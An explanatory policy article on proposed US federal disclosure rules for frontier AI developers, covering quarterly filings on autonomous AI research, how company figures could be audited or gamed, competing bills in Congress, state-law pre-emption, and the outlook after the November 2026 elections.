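The quarterly filing would cover four broad categories of work, one of which is safety, evaluation and oversight. The main figure in each would be the share of compute the company devotes to autonomous work. Companies could add their own estimates, such as how many researcher hours the AI had replaced, but only as a supplement. They would also report what share of the AI's output a person had examined, and whether human oversight was meaningful. That depends on whether people can and do step in before the output enters wider research, have time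 to assess each action, know enough to judge its safety, and keep control over the AI's decisions.

These shares would not reveal how much compute the work used. A company could report that AI agents working alone used 30 percent of its research compute without disclosing whether that was 10 million chip-hours or 100 million. The blueprint does not list total training compute or planned training runs as contents of a filing. A company's first filing would show that it had started a run of at least 10^26 FLOP, since only such companies have to file, but later filings would not show when it started another.

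### Could anyone check the figures?

Chip-hours are fairly easy to audit, because a company's own systems record which jobs ran on which chips. It's much harder to check whether a job was "autonomous".

Suppose a developer uses 30 million chip-hours for research in a quarter. AI agents choose and run experiments that take 9 million of them without human approval, so the autonomous share is 30 percent. The next quarter, an employee approves a batch of the agents' experiments each morning with a single click, and the company reclassifies 6 million chip-hours as supervised. The share falls to 10 percent, although the research has not changed. An auditor comparing the filing with the chip records would find every number correct.

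The figure for human review is meant to expose this, but a company could inflate that too. If the agents make 100,000 changes to the company's code and 90,000 are one-line edits, staff can review only those edits and report a review rate of 90 percent, having skipped the 10,000 changes most likely to matter. A regulator could prevent this by choosing the sample at random and giving more weight to work that used more compute. It could also check whether the company has enough reviewers. If 50 people completed 90,000 reviews in a quarter with 65 working days, each averaged about 28 a day, and an inspector could ask how long a serious review takes.

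A company could also lower its autonomous share by increasing the total. If it added a training run of 60 million chip-hours that people had planned and supervised, the original 9 million autonomous chip-hours would fall from 30 percent of the total to 10 percent. Reporting separate figures for each category would limit this only if the training run and the agents' experiments belonged in different categories. Requiring companies to report totals as well as shares would reveal the change immediately.

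*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) examines in more depth a similar disclosure, intended to verify that companies have moved compute away from research that makes models more capable. Each company would log the chip-hours used by every job, convert them to a common unit across chip types, sort the jobs by purpose and publish each purpose's share of compute. In the paper's illustration, capabilities research takes 66 percent of compute normally and 20 percent under an agreed slowdown.

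Dean and Larsen conclude that the basic version of this method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would be under heavy pressure to cheat. They argue that extra measures could limit the error to about 6 percent of a company's compute, though they base this figure on reasoning about possible attacks rather than a trial with real companies. An error of that size could hide a rise of a few percentage points from one quarter to the next, but not the difference between 66 and 20 percent.

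Companies would have less reason to cheat under the blueprint, because it would not limit how much research they automate. They would still have some reason, since a finding could lead to stricter reporting duties or show that a company had ignored its own safety framework.

The four-day filing depends on someone deciding that a change is material. If the company decides, it can treat a steady rise as a series of small changes and report none of them until the end of the quarter. A numerical rule, such as a rise of ten percentage points since the last filing, would be easier to enforce. The deadline also runs from discovery, so a company that measures less often can report later, as with California's incident reports.

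### Secrecy, penalties and the nine-year limit

Filings would be confidential, and Americans for Responsible Innovation relies on existing Freedom of Information Act exemptions to protect trade secrets. Companies would publish summaries only for the safety, evaluation and oversight category, which competitors would find least useful. The government would publish an annual report of the companies' combined figures, but with only a handful of companies, it would be hard to keep readers from working out each company's figures.

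Under the blueprint, no developer would face a penalty "for a truthful disclosure alone". This protects companies less than the ban on using answers given to statistical agencies in enforcement. Suppose a company's framework commits it to stop a project once AI agents do half the research, and the company truthfully reports 60 percent while the project continues. The regulator could not punish the company for the report, but could punish it for the broken commitment the report revealed. A cautious company might then make fewer commitments, but the regulator would set a minimum, which California does not.

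Penalties would apply to knowingly false statements and to failure to keep the required records. A company that finds and corrects its own mistakes in good faith would not be penalized. These rules would encourage corrections, but they would also let careless reporting go unpunished, because a company that never checks its figures doesn't know they are wrong. European law allows fines for negligent errors as well as deliberate ones. The record-keeping duty would partly make up for the lack of a negligence penalty, since government examiners could compare a filing with the company's records. The blueprint does not specify the size of the penalties.

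The whole scheme would end nine years after enactment unless Congress renewed it. Its functions would have staggered reviews during the later years, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would review each function before the scheme ended. That is a better plan than the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act had, with its last audit four days before the deadline. But the blueprint sets no date by which the reviews must finish, so the last one could again come just before the deadline.

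### The bills in Congress

The main bills overlap less than their titles suggest. Only the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act clearly calls for developers to report how much compute they used for training.

| Proposal | What developers would provide | Sanction | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint of Americans for Responsible Innovation | Quarterly filings on automated research, and reports of material changes | Penalties for knowing falsehood or missing records | Shares, but no total |
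| Secure AI Act (S. 5061) | The model itself, 21 days before release, and an entry in a public registry | At least $100,000 a day | Not requested |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | Risk disclosures, reports of critical incidents and outside audits | Civil or criminal penalties in the FRONTIER Act, a later bill by the same sponsors | Apparently not requested |
| AI Foundation Model Transparency Act (H.R. 8094) | Details of training data, compute, tests and risks | Federal Trade Commission enforcement | Requested |

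In July 2026, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, announced the Secure AI Act, which would make the government's current voluntary access to AI models mandatory. According to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), a developer would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) a model's weights and the software needed to run it at least 21 days before putting the model on the market. The developer would not need the agency's approval and could release the model even if the tests had not finished.

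The bill defines a frontier model by what it can do, or could do after modification, and a board at NIST would develop the tests. Officials could count a model's parameters from its weights, but they would not have the number of training tokens, which they would also need to estimate its training compute. They would get the model only after training had ended, and they would probably never get a model that the company used only internally.

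The minimum fine of $100,000 a day comes to $36.5 million a year, far above the Defense Production Act's $10,000. But the attorney general must first give the company notice and seven days to comply. A company could apparently release a model without telling the NSA, wait for the notice, hand over the model within the week and pay nothing. The government would then lose the 21 days of preparation that the bill is meant to provide.

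Senator Mark Warner's bill leaves incident reporting voluntary. His office's *A Framework for America's AI Future* (2026) describes a public database where companies could report incidents, along with a way to determine their causes. Companies that were slow to disclose incidents privately in 2026 are unlikely to volunteer embarrassing ones publicly.

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. It would require developers to disclose information about frontier models and obtain outside audits, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Large developers would also have to report critical safety incidents to the government, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Transformer's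 *The best AI bill yet may not get far* compares the draft's transparency rules to those of California and New York, neither of which requires developers to report total compute.

The draft's audits go further than those in Illinois because auditors licensed by CAISI would judge whether a company's safety measures were adequate for catastrophic risks, as well as whether the company followed its own framework. In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which also provides for licensed outside assessors. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), companies that did not comply could face civil or criminal penalties, and the commerce secretary could suspend a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk".

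Other bills, such as the AI Incident Reporting Act, focus on accidents. PYMNTS described one such bill in July as governing the disclosure of critical AI incidents. Such a law requires disclosure only after an accident, so officials would learn nothing from it about a training run that goes to plan.

Representatives Don Beyer, Mike Lawler and Sara Jacobs introduced the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act in March. It would have the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) write disclosure rules that cover, among other things, the computing power used to train a model, according to FedScoop's *Lawmakers want FTC to take on ‘black box’ AI foundation models*. The bill would exempt fully open-source models. The commission would set separate standards for what it receives and what the public sees (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). The commission could therefore keep the compute figure confidential, which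 would meet Google's objection that a published total helps competitors.

The bill is a consumer law, and Legisletter's *H.R. 8094* (2026) gives its coverage threshold as ten million monthly users. The commission would have a year to write the rules. A model in training has no users, so its developer would not have to report on it until it reached the threshold. The law would give researchers a better record of past training compute but would not give the government advance notice of new models.

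The FTC would enforce the rules under its powers against unfair or deceptive practices, after at least two weeks' notice. If the final law treated a breach as a violation of a trade rule, the commission could seek a fine for a first offence, which it usually can't do when a company merely breaks a public promise. *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) describes a related measure that senators were considering in the autumn, under which the FTC would enforce disclosure requirements for certain AI companies.

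### What developers want

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each published a blueprint for federal legislation, OpenAI's in June 2026, so the largest developers accept the need for some federal law. They disagree with their critics about how much power that law should give the government.

Anthropic went furthest by drafting a bill. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*, which relays a Politico report, describes a plan that would let the government block a model only if the model posed an imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. These thresholds resemble those in California's definition of catastrophic risk. Evaluators overseen by the Commerce Department would judge the danger, and only the department could ask a federal court in Washington to act. Truthout objects that developers might pay the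 evaluators. Anthropic replied that it had been recommending the bill's policies to federal and state lawmakers since June.

King & Spalding also report that leading developers have proposed a self-regulatory body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has discussed the idea with the developers. Such a body could standardise reports quickly because it would employ people who understand the technology, but the companies funding it would have an incentive to withhold information.

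Developers agree most clearly on wanting one set of rules. They have asked the federal government to lead on transparency so that they do not have to follow several state laws, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* (2026). In *Artificial Intelligence*, a statement of principles, the technology lobby group TechNet similarly asks policymakers to avoid diverging rules that could harm innovation and to rely on existing enforcement powers. Officials would then have little ability to require quarterly reports, since few existing powers outside the Defense Production Act let them do so.

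### Four objections

People usually object first to the amount of work. Americans for Responsible Innovation answer this by limiting the scheme to a handful of companies with large budgets. Most of the effort would go into sorting computing jobs into categories, which a company could build into the software that assigns work to its chips. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, test whether a policy would cost little or bring clear benefits even if automated research turns out to be harmless. They include more government visibility into that research among the policies that pass. Quarterly filings probably meet the test, while continuous inspection of every developer would be much more expensive for both the government and the companies.

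Leaks are a stronger objection, but how strong depends on what officials hold. A stolen quarterly filing would reveal how far a developer had automated its research, while someone who stole model weights submitted under Warner's bill could run the model itself. The blueprint calls for security that matches the sensitivity of the filings, which would require money and specialists.

In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin considers it entirely possible that the Chinese government is already stealing model weights from American developers. Even if it is, a second copy held by the US government would give thieves another target. Officials could avoid holding a copy by testing models on the companies' own computers.

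Regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control its regulator, is a danger in a field with so few experts. Under the blueprint, developers would advise on standards, but the regulator would set them. Government examiners would do all the inspections at first. If private inspectors later took over some of the work, their fees would pass through a fund run by the regulator, no inspector could depend too heavily on one developer, and inspectors would rotate. Both private inspectors and government staff would face limits on moving to or from jobs at developers.

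These rules would make it harder for a company to buy a favourable inspection, but also harder to recruit inspectors, because specialists who joined the government would give up some freedom to return to much better-paid jobs. Fist and colleagues warn that a new regulatory system could also concentrate power in a small set of companies. Reporting alone is unlikely to do this, since a new company would not have to file reports until it could afford a run of 10^26 FLOP.

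Critics can also object that any detailed law on AI will soon be out of date, so the blueprint puts only the broad categories in the statute and lets the regulator change the measurements. The regulator could add new dangers to the list of five but never remove one, so companies might have to keep addressing a danger that no longer worried anyone until Congress acted or the law expired. The main measure, AI agents' share of the work in each category, could also become less informative. Once agents do nearly all the work in a category, their share will stay close to 100 percent, and the figures on human review will matter more.

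### The dispute over state laws

Congress can override state laws on the same subject, which is called pre-emption. Whether it should do so has divided supporters of AI legislation more than any question about what companies should report.

The draft Great American AI Act would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. States could still apply general laws to AI and regulate how people use finished models. Representative Erin Houchin, a co-sponsor, said in a statement released with the draft and quoted by FedScoop that a patchwork of 50 state laws would make it harder for American companies to compete while doing little for consumers. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours of its release.

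Transformer describes a dilemma for people who want strong safety rules. The draft would begin to build the federal expertise that oversight needs, and Anton Leicht, a commentator it cites, argues that waiting for a better bill would waste time. But the draft would also bar states from strengthening their own safety laws for three years, and Congress had not yet passed any such laws. The ban might also block some state child safety laws without replacing them.

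The argument for a uniform rule is strongest for forms and definitions, because requiring a developer to describe the same accident in three ways does not improve safety. The argument is weaker for substantive requirements, because the three state laws are already very similar.

Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes a narrower kind of pre-emption. Compliance with the federal law would satisfy a state requirement only if the federal duty covered the same conduct and was at least as protective. If the federal law required incident reports within 72 hours, for example, a single report could also satisfy California's 15-day deadline, provided the federal definition of an incident included everything in California's. New York's duty to register would remain unless the federal law had an equivalent. Companies would avoid most duplicate filing, but courts would sometimes have to settle disputes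 between companies and states over whether two duties matched.

This approach would also do less damage if Congress let the federal law lapse, as it has twice with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act. Developers would still have to file their state reports. Under a broad ban, states that had stopped running their own schemes would need time to restart them.

The Trump administration had earlier looked for a way around Congress through a December 2025 executive order on state AI laws, which told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. An agency can displace state law only within the powers Congress has given it, and the FCC's powers cover communications such as telephone and broadcasting, so a standard for AI training would have faced an obvious legal challenge. A year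 later, California's law was still in force, New York's was about to take effect, and no federal standard had displaced either. Congress was still debating the question. In September 2026, Senate negotiators were discussing a bill that would make developers prove they took reasonable care and would stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026).

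### After the November elections

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Bills that have not passed when the old Congress ends in early January die, and their sponsors must reintroduce them. In July, King & Spalding judged that Warner's bills were unlikely to pass in their current form before that Congress ended. The AI Foundation Model Transparency Act had been with a House committee since March.

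The FRONTIER Act was changing the most. Lau and colleagues relay a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting it to override only state laws that were less strict. Her version would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audits for AI systems that help build their successors. These changes would bring it close to the blueprint on both pre-emption and reporting. In the Senate, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, had published her own framework for catastrophic AI risks in October, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

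Even with these majorities, Democrats cannot pass a reporting law alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, so at least four Republicans would have to join all 56 Democrats. President Trump has suggested that he would not sign new rules for AI. Overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, so 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives would have to join the Democrats. Wiblin thinks it would be hard to override a veto of a strong bill, but sees signs that mandatory incident reporting and whistleblower protection might attract enough votes. Congress could also attach a reporting duty to a spending or defence bill that the president would find hard to veto.

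Support for quarterly reports on automated research is less established than support for incident reports. The new leaders also had not agreed on who would write an AI bill. The Center for American Progress' *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* argues for a special committee of both houses to deal with automated research, but some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special AI panel because it would take work away from their own committees. Trahan also risked losing the support of her Republican co-author, Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes by 1 December. She was considering going ahead without him.
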